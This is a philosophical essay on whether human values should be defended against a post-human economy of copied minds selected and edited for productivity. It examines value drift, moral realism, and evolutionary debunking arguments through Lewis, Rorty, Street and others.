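# Whether human values should be defended against a more productive post-human future

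## The question and the terms it needs

Human values have changed throughout history, and economic competition and new technology may change them much further. Philosophers, economists and futurists disagree about whether a richer society would be worse for having lost the values people hold today, and about what people now alive would be justified in doing to prevent the loss. An imagined case, the contented worker, illustrates most of the disagreement. The contented worker is a future mind that employers have selected to want nothing but its work. It lives inside a computer, in rich surroundings, without hunger, illness or pain. It is happy and does not miss leisure, love or idle thought. Suppose the world holds trillions of such workers and hardly anybody else. What, if anything, is wrong with that world?

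The surroundings come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*. He was considering emulations, which are computer copies of human minds. Virtual scenery costs little, so they might work in mountaintop palaces or beside a lagoon, at the right temperature and with no insects. The digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery would make their mood easy to adjust, and investors would pick whichever mood made them most productive. That might be joyful eagerness, as with the contented worker, or an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes, and Bostrom saw no compelling reason to expect the happier outcome. He found surveys of people alive today (who rate their happiness at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4) of little help, because moods that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit modified minds in a virtual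 economy.

The narrowed desires come from *Book Review* (2016), a Slate Star Codex post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. It discusses *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson forecasts a society of copied minds, or "ems". Alexander reasoned that an employer could copy only people who like long hours, then suppress their sexual desire, apply something like a stimulant to the one brain region where it helps, and keep control of the switch to their reward centres. These people would think only about the task in front of them and would not want to think about anything else.

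The usual complaints about bad working lives do not apply here, because nobody suffers or has an unmet wish. Alexander himself granted that, on utilitarian grounds, it is hard to argue with a world where everyone is really happy working eighteen hours a day. Bostrom warned against objecting to such a life by imagining oneself in the worker's place. A reader's horror at never seeing her family again is no evidence of how the worker feels. But he also noted that the outcome might be deeply objectionable on other grounds even if all the workers were constantly pleased, and that rival moral theories disagree about what those grounds are.

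The grounds for objecting can be very different. One person may hold that love and curiosity are good things for a world to contain, whether or not anybody misses them. Another may object that an employer chose the worker's desires for profit. If the worker's narrow desires had arisen by chance, only the first objection would apply.

The case also assumes that the worker is conscious. Bostrom considered a later stage in which competition favours machines that are not conscious, and he thought this could remove almost all value from the future. That case is in one way easier to judge, because the machines would feel no happiness.

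### Prediction, evaluation and action

People who argue about post-human futures often fail to separate three questions: whether values will change, whether the change would be bad, and whether people now living may act to prevent it. These are questions of prediction, evaluation and action, and they need different kinds of evidence.

In *Axiological Futurism*, which proposes a systematic study of future values, John Danaher points out that most societies long regarded slaves and women as morally inferior to property-owning men, and that this view declined over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. He infers that values will probably change again. An online essay, *the future of values*, adds that new institutions can tip a previously even balance between altruism and selfishness by making one of them easier to act on, without any individual having to change.

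None of this settles whether losing human values would be bad. *value deathism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is named after the habit of people who are convinced that death is unavoidable and persuade themselves that it is welcome. The post claims that many people likewise decide that losing their values is fine because they think it likely. One reader replied that likelihood and desirability do bear on each other. Somebody who wants to square the circle with Euclidean geometry, and learns that it is impossible, should stop trying and even stop wanting to. The reader is right that this person should stop trying, but less convincing about the wanting. A doctor who cannot save a patient stops the treatment, but she has no reason to conclude that the death is no loss.

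The step from evaluation to action is just as long. Consider a grandmother whose grandchildren are giving up the family's religion. She thinks this a real loss, for them and for the world, and she may be right. It does not follow that she may lock them in the house, read their letters or keep them out of school. She can answer yes to the question whether the change is bad and no to the question whether she may prevent it, and nobody would accuse her of inconsistency. (She may still argue with them, of course. What she may do depends on the means as well as the end.)

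Hanson has given an answer close to hers on the scale of civilisation. In one of the remarks that *value deathism* argues against, he called it "ok (if not ideal)" for later generations to move away from our values, as we have moved away from those of earlier ones. He also thought the risks of attempting a world government to prevent this seemed worse overall. Someone could agree with him about world government while judging the contented workers' world far more harshly than he does. Similarly, an argument that nobody has the right to stop a change doesn't establish how bad the change is.

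Danaher describes a related division within moral theory, between an account of what is good or bad and an account of what is right or wrong. He thinks people need the account of good and bad before they can work out what to do, but adds that it does not shape the account of right and wrong in any simple way. This is a reason to evaluate before deciding how to act, but not to base the decision on the evaluation alone.

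### What changes, and how

A post-human society is one whose main members are no longer biological humans as we know them. They may be altered humans, copied minds or machines. The term is neutral, although some people welcome the prospect. Transhumanists, as Bostrom describes them, see human nature as a "work-in-progress" that people can learn to remould.

Optimisation here means reshaping minds and institutions, by design or by selection, towards whatever produces or spreads most. An employer who reduces a worker's sexual desire to raise output is optimising by design. Selection is at work if firms with single-minded workers grow and their rivals close, because the population then becomes more single-minded even though nobody intended it. Some of the literature uses the word in a nearly opposite sense. *Value deathism* warns that the future "won't be optimized according to our values",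 meaning that nobody will arrange the world to suit what people now care about. Optimisation for output might bring about that very future.

Provincial values are values that people hold because of their species, place and period. Some belong to particular cultures. Danaher cites the philosopher Owen Flanagan's comparison of Buddhist communities, which usually deny or play down the value of the individual self and of righteous anger, with Western liberal communities, which embrace both. Other provincial values, such as an aversion to stabbing someone who has just saved your life, seem to belong to the species. A reader of *value deathism* drew this distinction and suspected that the two sides were talking past each other, because people who were relaxed about value change had cultural values in mind and people who were worried about it had human ones in mind. If that is right, past changes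 in morals are weaker evidence about the contented worker than they look, because people who gave up their grandparents' views on sex or usury still fell in love and let their minds wander.

Value drift is a change in what a society or lineage values that does not come from learning or better reasoning. Changing attitudes toward lending at interest illustrate learning instead. Many earlier societies condemned the practice, and another reader of the same post believed that his ancestors would change their minds if they could see how well loans work in a modern economy. If he is right, and if his ancestors' underlying concern was that lenders should not ruin the poor, then that concern survives and a belief about what lending does to people has changed.

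A clear case of drift would be a workforce of a hundred in which ninety-nine want their evenings free and one does not care. The employer keeps all of them but copies only the one, and the number of copies doubles every month. After ten months there are 1,024 workers who do not care about evenings and still ninety-nine who do. The indifferent now make up 91 per cent of the workforce, although nobody has changed her mind or discovered anything about evenings. Alexander feared this mechanism in particular, because the moral horror of 99 per cent of people could be ignored in an economy that copied the 1 per cent who do not share it.

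A rough test for separating the cases is whether the people who held the old value would accept the change if they had the later knowledge and time to think. The ancestors who condemned interest perhaps would, but the ninety-nine have been given nothing new to consider. The test also explains why someone can resist drift without wanting to keep morality fixed. One participant in the LessWrong discussion said his present values included wanting future decisions to be made by those who had seen what the future was like and reflected on it.

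Drift is not bad by definition, though. At puberty, hormonal changes lead people to value sex without any argument or discovery, and few adults would want that undone. Calling the contented worker a product of drift therefore describes its history but doesn't settle whether that history produced something worse.

### Three ways to be arbitrary

Alexander gives the case for resistance to a speaker who admits, "I know my values are provincial and arbitrary", but will defend them anyway. How much the speaker concedes depends on what "arbitrary" means. A value may be contingent in origin, meaning that its holder would have had a different one with another ancestry or upbringing. It may be unsupported by reasons, so that its holder can say nothing in its favour that ought to matter to anyone else. Or it may be replaceable without loss, so that nothing of worth would disappear if another value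 took its place.

A mother's love for her own child is arbitrary only in its origin. She loves as she does because she descends from animals that cared for their young, and she loves this child because this child happened to be born to her. If she had conceived a month later, she would love a different child. But she also has reasons for her love that a stranger can appreciate, because the child depends on her and they have a history together. If someone offered to exchange the child for another who was equally healthy and charming, with a pill to transfer her affection, she would be right to think that the exchange would destroy something.

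Other attachments combine the senses differently. A country's rule of driving on the left is contingent, and if every driver switched to the right on the same night, the country would lose nothing beyond the cost of new signs. But each driver has a good reason to keep left while the others do. A football supporter would have followed another club if he had grown up in another town, and he may have no reason for his loyalty that should persuade a neutral. Yet he, and perhaps the town, would lose something if he stopped caring about the results.

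So the admission in Alexander's sentence may do his position little harm or may defeat it. If he concedes only that his values have a contingent origin, he concedes something true of every value, including the contented worker's love of its work, which exists because an employer found it profitable. If he concedes that he has no reasons for his values, he can still fight for them but cannot expect others to join him on the merits. If he concedes that something else could replace them without loss, he has no grounds for the sacrifice he proposes. Arguments that move from "evolution gave us this" to "we might as well let it go" start from the mildest concession and end at the most damaging one, so they need a further premise to connect the two.

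### Whether a whole society can be mistaken

Moral realists agree that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true, according to Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's *Moral Realism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2005). Many realists add that these facts do not depend on human thought and practice, so some value claims are true whatever anyone's attitudes. This stronger form matters most for the contented worker. If it is correct, a society of trillions could agree that nothing but work is worth wanting and be wrong, just as a society can agree that the sun goes round the earth. But realism does not automatically support present values, because we could be the ones in error. In a 2020 survey, 62 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, up from 56 per cent in 2009.

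Moral antirealism is the denial of that stronger view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* (2007) distinguishes three forms. Noncognitivists hold that moral judgements do not aim at truth. For A. J. Ayer, to say that stealing money is wrong was to say "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Error theorists think that moral judgements aim at truth but are never true, so they view morality as an atheist views religion. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but think that mental activity of some kind constitutes them.

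These positions have different implications for whether a society's values can be mistaken. According to the error theory, every society is mistaken, including ours and the contented workers', and the theory gives no moral reason to prefer one to the other. A noncognitivist can disapprove of the workers' way of life. Many modern noncognitivists also accept a minimal notion of truth, on which anyone entitled to say "that life is impoverished" is equally entitled to say that it is true. A noncognitivist who accepts this notion can sincerely call the workers mistaken, but she cannot appeal to anything beyond attitudes to show that hers are the right ones.

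Among views that tie moral facts to minds, the answer depends on whose minds and in what condition. If the facts depend on what people would accept after full information and careful reflection, a society that has not reflected can be wrong by its own standards. Cultural relativism leaves less room for error. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* defines relativism as the view that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a standpoint, such as that of a culture or a period, and that no standpoint is privileged over the rest. Shelly Kagan's *Answering Moral Skepticism* explains that, on one version, an act is permissible, "full stop", if the relevant society's code permits it, and anyone who denies this is mistaken. A single worker could then misread its society's code, and the whole society could be wrong about the facts to which it applies the code, but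 the society's basic values could not be wrong. A visitor from the present who condemned the workers for doing what their code permits would be mistaken, whatever her own code said.

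## 1943 to 1989: standing by convictions known to be contingent

In *The Abolition of Man* (1944), a book of three lectures he gave in February 1943, the literary scholar C. S. Lewis asked what would happen if one generation learned to give its descendants whatever values it pleased. He started from a school textbook's claim that a man who calls a waterfall sublime is only describing his own feelings. Lewis held that some things merit certain responses whether or not anybody has them. He did not enjoy the company of small children, for instance, and regarded this as a defect in himself, like tone deafness. He used the Chinese word "Tao" for this belief in objective value, and for the duties he found in moral traditions everywhere, such as kindness to strangers, care for parents and good faith.

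### Lewis's argument about planners

Lewis thought that power over nature was always a power of some people over others. Whoever owns the aeroplanes, for example, decides who may fly. Over longer periods it becomes a power of earlier generations over later ones, because people who control breeding and education decide who will exist and what they will be like. If one generation, perhaps in the thirtieth century, perfected these techniques, the billions born afterwards would have to live with the choices of a few hundred planners. Later writers call such an outcome lock-in, meaning that values have been fixed so firmly that later generations cannot change them. Better machines would not free the descendants, because the planners would also have settled what the descendants want to do with the machines. An employer could safely give the contented worker the tools to rewrite its own desires,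 because the worker would not want to use them.

Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young. Their plans, such as Locke's wish that children have leaky shoes and no inclination for poetry, mostly failed, and Lewis was glad of it. Parents and teachers were also bound by the standard they taught. A Roman father who told his son that it was sweet and seemly to die for his country believed it himself. Lewis's planners, whom he called the Conditioners, see conscience as something they know how to produce, and they have to decide what kind to produce. They cannot consult their duty, because they must also decide whether anybody will still have a sense of duty. Lewis compared this to a trial in which the accused is also the judge. The survival of the species will not serve as a standard either, since the planners can choose whether anyone will care about it.

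He concluded that the planners would have only their impulses left. "I want" never depended on a justification, so it survives after "it is good" has gone. The planners will act on whichever impulse is strongest, which depends on heredity, digestion and the weather. Some of their impulses may be kind, but only by luck. Nature, which they thought they had conquered, will rule them and, through them, everyone who comes later.

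Lewis said that the conditioned would be "artefacts" rather than men, though he did not assume that they would be unhappy. He called their society "the world of post-humanity". The novelist Ayn Rand objected, in marginal notes reproduced on the website Lewisiana, that this equates being human with keeping to tradition. Her objection has some force. If living by the Tao is part of what "human" means, then people without the Tao are by definition not human, but it takes a further argument to show that the world is worse for containing them.

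### Whether planners could keep some of their values

The conclusion about impulses requires planners who have put every value in question at once, and Lewis had a reason for thinking they would have to. In his second lecture, he considered reformers who dismiss traditional values as sentiment but keep one of their own, such as the welfare of posterity. He argued that they cannot derive this value from facts, because facts alone don't establish what anyone should do. Nor can they derive it from instinct, because instincts conflict and ranking them requires some other standard. In his view, they have taken it from the tradition, which also includes duties to parents and ancestors that they reject, and he asked how it could have authority if those duties have none.

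This shows that a reformer needs a reason for keeping one value and dropping another, but not that no such reason exists. Lewis himself described how to find one. He compared a legitimate moral reformer to a great poet, who changes his native language in keeping with its existing character, rather than to a theorist who redesigns it from outside for commercial convenience. Such a reformer shows that a precept conflicts with another that its defenders consider more fundamental. Someone who has inherited both a duty to love strangers and a custom of enslaving them can appeal to the duty to argue against the custom, even if she knows exactly how brains produce consciences. A planner who made her descendants less cruel, and left their honesty and affection alone, might have the same reason as this reformer, although her means would raise separate questions.

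People who can change everything do not have to change it all at once. A parliament may be free to amend any article of its constitution, including the one on amendments, but it still votes under the amendment rules currently in force.

In *The Invention of Man* (2008), Gregory Jordan made a related reply, using the example of a man who likes chocolate but wishes he didn't. The man is judging one motive by another, and he can also ask what part chocolate has played in his life and what part it will probably play later. He doesn't need the Tao to do this, and it gives him more to judge by than his current craving. But Jordan granted that the man's state of mind when he first decides would be "uniquely critical", because everything that follows depends on it. Jordan also chose not to address Lewis's fear of an elite that remakes other people, so his reply applies better to a man who alters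 himself than to an employer who designs a workforce.

Joe Carlsmith, in *On the abolition of man* (2024), answered the courtroom comparison directly. A planner who can make herself love rocks and suffering in place of joy and beauty can refuse, because she would then create a world of rocks and suffering, which she does not want. Lewis would say that she is using her love of joy to judge that same love. Carlsmith accepts this, and thinks that a person who finds no Tao to consult has to be both judge and judged. He is right that she isn't confused and that she has more than whims to guide her. But her answer doesn't show that her values are good. A contented worker who was offered a taste for leisure could likewise refuse it because less work would get done.

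Carlsmith also disputed Lewis's claim that planners enslave the people whose values they choose. He distinguished between altering Alice, who loves paperclips, so that she loves joy, and creating Bob, who loves joy from the start, instead of Alice. Altering Alice overrides what she wants. Bob is glad to exist and acts on his own desires, which would have had causes even if nobody had planned them. Alexander's employer does both, since he selects whom to copy and then edits the copies' desires. Carlsmith's distinction counts against the editing but much less clearly against the copying. Yet he did not think creating people was always innocent, and gave the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself.

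Lewis's last step fails because planners could keep some values while revising others. A narrower version of his worry about power still holds. If the values they keep are bad, they have no others with which to correct them, and descendants designed to agree with the planners will not notice the mistake.

### Berlin's civilised person and Sandel's question

Lewis left his audience a choice between absolute values and mere impulse. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his inaugural lecture at Oxford in 1958, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described a person guided by neither. The lecture attacks the belief that all good things must fit together in one final solution, which Berlin blamed more than any other belief for the slaughter of individuals in the name of great historical ideals. He observed at the start that when people agree about ends, the only questions left are about means, and those are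 technical rather than political. The contented workers live in such a world, where they have nothing to argue about except how to work better.

Berlin ended by quoting the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought a civilised man differs from a barbarian in being able to "realise the relative validity of one's convictions and yet stand for them unflinchingly". Alexander expressed the same attitude more bluntly when he defended his provincial values in 2016.

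Much depends on what "relative validity" means. Schubert Ogden, in *The Notebooks of Schubert Ogden*, agreed with the philosopher Michael Lynch that the point of the sentence is that people are fallible and should hold their views about what matters as open to revision. On that reading, standing firm is not very puzzling. A surgeon operates on a diagnosis she knows could be wrong because it is the best she has and the patient cannot wait. But a fallible belief isn't a relative one. Astronomers may be wrong about a star's age, but that doesn't mean its age differs from person to person. Schumpeter's phrase suggests that a conviction can be valid for some people and not for others, which is the idea that troubled Berlin's critics.

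Leo Strauss had already approached relativism through Berlin's account of freedom in *Relativism* (1961). In his introduction to *Liberalism and Its Critics* (1984), the political philosopher Michael Sandel asked, "If one's convictions are only relatively valid, why stand for them unflinchingly?" He also asked what could give freedom its privileged place if it was just one value among many, as Berlin's picture of conflicting ideals seemed to imply.

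Sandel was asking Berlin both for a reason to stand by one's convictions and for proof that they matter more than anything they might conflict with. It is possible to give the reason without the proof. A woman may have excellent reasons for keeping a promise to her sister without being able to show that promises outrank every competing concern.

### Rorty's reply

The American philosopher Richard Rorty replied to Sandel in *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989). He had published an early version of the argument, *The Contingency of Community*, in the London Review of Books in 1986. Rorty argued that if calling a conviction "only relatively valid" means that its holder can justify it only to people who share certain other beliefs, the phrase marks no useful contrast. The same is true of every conviction except platitudes and mathematical truths, which nobody needs courage to defend. In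 his view, a person uses her central convictions to tell good people from bad, and she should not expect to argue bad people into accepting them.

A defender of absolute validity could answer that he meant only justification to every uncorrupted person. Rorty thought this answer presupposes a self with two parts, one shared with the divine and the other with the animals, and he saw no reason to believe in such a self. Lewis agreed with Rorty that argument could not reach everybody, and he cited Aristotle's view that only people who have been well brought up can usefully study ethics. But Lewis thought the people it could not reach were failing to see something, whereas Rorty thought they spoke a different moral language.

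A moral realist can answer the argument about contrast. If nothing anyone could say would have moved a certain slave owner in 1800, then abolitionists could not justify their conviction to every audience. It does not follow that slavery was wrong only for abolitionists, just as the shape of the earth does not become relative because some people will not look at the evidence. The realist can still distinguish convictions that are true whatever anyone thinks from convictions that are not, as long as she gives up the idea that the true ones will persuade everybody.

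Rorty rejected this contrast as well. He denied that we can judge a particular historical vocabulary from any standpoint outside it, and said that a liberal society is content to call "true" whatever emerges from free and open encounters. If he is right, there is only justification to one audience or another, and "only relatively valid" does lose its point. But his reply to Sandel then depends on his whole philosophy of language, which Sandel had no obligation to accept. Rorty admitted this, writing that he would try to make his critics' vocabulary "look bad, thereby changing the subject", rather than answer their objections directly.

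Changing the subject can be the right response to a question. As Rorty pointed out, blasphemy is not a problem for someone who does not believe in God. But he also answered the question about steadfastness, by comparing loyalty to liberal institutions with loyalty to a friend. Nobody can prove that a friend deserves their friendship by criteria that every rational being must accept, and people don't drop a friend on discovering that they met only because a train was late. Lewis, from the opposite side, gave this some support when he said he would rather play cards with a sceptic who had grown up believing that "a gentleman does not cheat" than with an irreproachable moral philosopher who had grown up among cardsharps. If upbringing holds people to their convictions better than argument does, they can remain steadfast without a proof.

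The comparison with friendship is less helpful in deciding whether some values are better than others. My loyalty to Jones gives you no reason to prefer him to your own friends. Rorty's liberal can explain why she keeps her values, and she can compare her society favourably with others by her own standards. Rorty granted that this justification is circular but held that no other kind is available. He replaced this part of Sandel's challenge with the question of what liberals can say to one another about the institutions they already support.

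Some also worry that such loyalty will not last. The abstract of *Irony's Commitment* asks why Rorty expected irony to serve liberal democracy rather than undermine commitment to it, and lists Michael Williams, J. B. Schneewind and Jonathan Lear among his critics. Rorty (1992), in *Trotsky and the Wild Orchids*, reported that conservatives accused him of weakening the moral fibre of the young. Lewis's distinction between teaching and conditioning suggests a more careful version of this accusation, that a parent who has seen through a value can pass it on only as propaganda. But Lewis's example of propaganda was a teacher who does not share the feeling he instils. A mother who thinks her hatred of cruelty is a historical accident may still hate cruelty, and she can teach her daughter to hate it without pretending.

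### Whether a cruel society could say the same

Any community can justify its practices with a circular argument. The masters in a slaveholding aristocracy can defend their leisure by pointing to the poetry it produces, and defend the poetry by appealing to the taste of people with leisure. They can concede that this would not convince outsiders, and add that no conviction worth having convinces everybody.

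Rorty's account of morality makes it harder to criticise them. He took from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars the idea that an immoral action is "the sort of thing we don't do", and he welcomed the consequence that nobody can then ask whether her own society is a moral one. He also held that what counts as cruelty depends on the language people speak. The philosopher Cheryl Misak asked, in Forma de Vida, whether Rorty's view would also let somebody take a fascist stand in public life, and said that we need a philosophy that serves us better. (She went on to a more charitable reading, on which he was rightly concerned with a real tension: people take their beliefs to be true while knowing that those beliefs have accidental histories.)

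Rorty's ideal society permits any change that people bring about by persuasion, but none by force. It protects poets and dissidents in particular, because he thought that only people who talk differently can make a society notice cruelties it has come to regard as normal. In *Rorty against Rorty*, Gaskill describes Rorty's central aim as preventing people from invoking God, Reason or physics to make others shut up. Rorty's liberalism therefore rules out a regime that whips slaves for speaking plainly. But the preference for persuasion is itself a liberal conviction. Rorty offered the slaveholders no reason to share it, and they could use his argument about validity as readily as liberals could.

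Jürgen Habermas raised a similar objection, quoted in Voparil (2026), that once "validity-for-us" replaces truth, nothing explains why a speaker should seek agreement. The slaveholders already agree with one another, so why should they listen to the slaves? Rorty's answer, as La Vie des idées (2022) presents it, was to ask people to widen the circle to whom they justify themselves, and he noted that those who proclaim universal truth often make no effort to do so. This is a fair point about conduct, since inquisitors believed in objective truth and still did not listen to the people they judged. But Rorty can tell an inquisitor only that liberals find him cruel, while a realist can say that he is mistaken about how to treat people.

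In a letter to the London Review of Books in December 1986, a reader attacked the claim about language. The reader argued that an oak tree can be harmed and a rock cannot, so what is good or bad for a living thing depends on what kind of thing it is, and human nature can support a human ethic. This is a strong reply in the case of slaves, because a whip hurts them whatever vocabulary people use. It is much weaker in the case of the contented worker, because an employer who changes a creature's nature also changes what harms it, and lack of leisure may harm that worker no more than lack of sunlight harms a rock.

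Rorty could object to the workers' world on other grounds, because nobody there lets her mind wander and so there will be no poets and no new ways of speaking. He could also object to an employer who edits desires, since he distinguished Socratic dialogue from hypnotic suggestion. He admitted, though, that there was no neat line between persuasion and force. Steve Fuller, in another letter to the same magazine, hoped that sociologists might learn enough to change vocabularies deliberately, perhaps without announcing the aim. Such a programme might resemble what Lewis feared even if it used only words.

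Copying is harder for Rorty to assess than editing or covert persuasion because his rule covers only how people may change one another's minds. The ninety-nine workers who wanted their evenings free could speak and argue throughout, and nobody forced or persuaded them to give up their values, but copies of their indifferent colleague came to outnumber them.

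## From 2006: whether evolution makes our values arbitrary

Rorty traced our convictions to accidents of language and history. Evolution is an older accident that also shaped them. Charles Darwin speculated in 1871 that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If he was right, even the values that all cultures share are particular to our species, which could have evolved to hold different ones.

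According to evolutionary debunking arguments, this fact means we have no grounds for thinking our value judgements true, because evolution influenced them. If such an argument succeeds, it shows that no reasons support our values, which is a premise missing from the claim that we might as well give up whatever evolution gave us.

### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, directed an argument of this kind at realists. She had in mind the stronger form of realism, on which some truths about value do not depend even on the attitudes we would have after reflection. Her argument has five steps:

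1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
2. Realists must say whether this influence is related to the independent truths about value.
3. If it is not related, only a coincidence could have made our value judgements mostly accurate, so most of them are probably wrong.
4. If it is related, selection must have favoured ancestors who could perceive the truths, but a simpler and clearer explanation of our judgements does not mention such truths at all.
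5. Realists must therefore accept either an implausible scepticism or a poor scientific hypothesis, and the better course is to give up realism.

The evidence that natural selection influenced our values comes from both the judgements people make and the ones they could make but don't. Almost everywhere, people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that they should return a kindness. Chimpanzees also seem somewhat inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. No widespread morality includes the view that a kindness is a reason to injure the person who did it. A creature that saw danger as a reason to do something would soon have died.

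Street argued that we inherit simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a response, rather than beliefs such as "one ought to help those who help you". Selection acted on these tendencies long before anyone could put the feeling into words, and they later shaped our considered judgements. People can notice a tendency and reject it, but if we had evolved more like lions, our considered morality would have differed too. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers soon accept the killers as mates. Street called her evolutionary claims speculative and said her argument depended on their being roughly right.

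Suppose a realist denies any link between natural selection and the truth about value. Street compared this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. The realist may answer that thousands of years of reflection have also guided people's values. Street agreed that reflection has changed those values a great deal, but pointed out that people always assess some value judgements using others. If selection distorted all of these judgements, it also distorted the ones people use to correct the rest.

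A realist could instead say that selection helped us to see the truth. Derek Parfit suggested that we may have been selected for our ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were selected for speed. Street replied that this is a scientific hypothesis and has to compete with others. Her own was that value judgements connect circumstances to useful behaviour, much as a reflex makes a hand pull back from a hot surface. Ancestors who thought they should care for their young left more descendants because they cared for them, whether or not the thought was true. Noticing a fire helps an animal avoid being burned, but it is much less obvious how an animal would benefit from noticing a truth about value that has no physical effects. Her hypothesis also explains judgements that many people now reject, such as the belief that outsiders deserve worse treatment, whereas the realist can hardly say that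 this belief spread because it was true.

Some realists identify facts about value with natural facts, which do have physical effects. Street replied that these realists still have to work out which natural facts are the facts about value, and that they rely on their evolved judgements to do it.

The contented worker faces the same dilemma. Its employer selected it for output, regardless of whether its belief that only work matters is true. Anyone who uses Street's argument to discredit our love of leisure must also distrust the worker's love of work.

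### Two defences of realism

David Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepted that realists must explain why our beliefs about value match the independent truths. He proposed a pre-established harmony, in which two things match because a third factor explains both, although neither causes the other. The third factor is that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushes creatures towards beliefs that help them survive, so those beliefs will tend to favour something good, and many of them will be true, even though no ancestor ever benefited from perceiving a value.

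This challenges Street's claim that a realist who asserts any relation must say that our ancestors perceived the truth. Enoch can accept her account of how the judgements spread, but he needs the premise that survival is good, which selection would have led us to believe whether or not it was true. Street has called such assumptions "trivially question-begging" in a manuscript quoted in Katia Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014).

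Enoch's explanation is also hard to use against the contented worker, because a philosopher among the workers could copy it. She could argue that employers selected beliefs that raise output, and that output is at least somewhat good, so the workers' beliefs are mostly true. Enoch has shown how a realist who already trusts some of her values can explain their accuracy, but his explanation doesn't help someone decide whether to trust her own values or the worker's.

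Vavova defended realism differently. She thought debunkers confused two different challenges. One is to give a reason for trusting our value beliefs that doesn't depend on any of them. We cannot do that, but we cannot do it for perception either. If we set aside everything we have learned through the senses, including the theory of evolution, we have nothing left to check them with. This challenge is ordinary scepticism, and evolutionary biology does not strengthen it.

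The other challenge is to take account of scientific evidence that our value beliefs are mistaken. A debunker has to show that the beliefs that helped our ancestors reproduce differ from the true ones. Vavova agreed that they do. Suspicion of people who look unlike us may once have been useful, for instance, but racial discrimination is wrong. Saying so, however, relies on a moral belief. If the debunker allows such beliefs, the realist may also assume that pain is bad and survival good, and can then argue that selection often led us in the right direction. If the debunker allows none, morality could be about anything, and she cannot say how far our beliefs are from the truth.

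This may ask too much of the debunker. Someone who learns that a thermometer's needle is painted on can stop trusting it without knowing today's temperature. Vavova could reply that this person at least knows that temperatures vary while the needle stays still. Street has tried to supply something comparable for values by arguing that there are infinitely many coherent systems of value, so it would be a striking coincidence if one's own were right. Vavova answered that there are also infinitely many coherent but mistaken systems of belief about everything else. If she is right, realists have no more reason to doubt that cruelty is bad than to doubt that there is a table in front of them, though this won't reassure anyone who already found values more doubtful than tables.

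Vavova concluded that a debunking argument generally becomes weaker as it calls more into question, because it leaves us less to use in identifying an error. Narrow arguments can work well. In experiments she cites, people rated otherwise identical CVs more highly when the applicant had a stereotypically white name. A recruiter who learns this, and who thinks names are irrelevant, has good reason to distrust her own rankings. Similarly, a reader who recoils from the contented workers' world could ask whether she would recoil as much if the workers had human bodies and familiar names. If her verdict changed, she would have reason to doubt it. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova posed this as a dilemma for the debunker: either evolution gives us no reason to worry about our moral beliefs, or we have the means to correct them.

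### Whether evolution discredits only partial values

Some philosophers have hoped for an argument that discredits only part of morality. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, used evolution to settle a problem left open by the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick found it equally reasonable to pursue one's own good and to give everyone's good the same weight, and could not say which should prevail when they conflict.

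De Lazari-Radek and Singer argued that selection explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, but not why they believe that one individual's good matters no more than another's, because acting on that belief brings no reproductive advantage. They thought the belief came from reason. In their view, selection favoured reasoning because it is useful in general, but reasoning also lets creatures discover truths that don't help them reproduce, as mathematicians do. They added that leading thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism had arrived at something like impartial benevolence.

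Street had already considered the idea that we grasp truths about value through a capacity that evolved for other purposes. She thought such a specialised capacity was no more likely than the human eye to have arisen as an accidental by-product. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that their principle requires no special faculty, only the reasoning people use elsewhere. That answer is more plausible for one abstract principle than for a whole morality.

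If they are right, evolution discredits some provincial values. Suppose a woman prefers a future with a few million people like herself to one with trillions of contented workers, simply because the people would be her own kind. Evolution would explain her preference and discredit it, and each worker's good would count as much as hers. If happiness is the only thing good for anybody, the workers' world would then be far better than the one she prefers.

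But she may instead object because she thinks love and idle thought improve any life, including a stranger's or a worker's. That belief favours nobody, so an argument against favouritism does not apply to it. To discredit it, a debunker would have to extend the argument to beliefs about what makes a life go well.

Guy Kahane argues in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that the argument goes wrong over such beliefs. A principle of promoting everyone's good equally gives no guidance until we know what is good for people. Utilitarians usually say that pleasure is good and suffering is bad, but natural selection explains this judgement more easily than almost any other. Street had asked readers to imagine how few descendants a creature would leave if it enjoyed feeling its bones break. De Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves required that a reliable intuition have no plausible evolutionary explanation,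 and the conviction that suffering is bad fails this test. They could still be impartially concerned for the good of others, but they would no longer know what that good is.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had noticed the difficulty and answered that if evolution undermines every theory of well-being, it gives us no reason to prefer one to another, so the debate between the theories stands as it did before. Kahane compared them to cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great and then discover that they admire him only because he brainwashed them. The members should not resume their disagreement, because they no longer have any reason to think him great.

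Their explanation of selfishness also depends on beliefs about well-being. An animal disposed to put itself first gains nothing unless it has some idea of what is good for it. Selection must therefore have produced the disposition together with beliefs about pain, pleasure and death, and whatever discredits the disposition or any of these beliefs discredits the rest.

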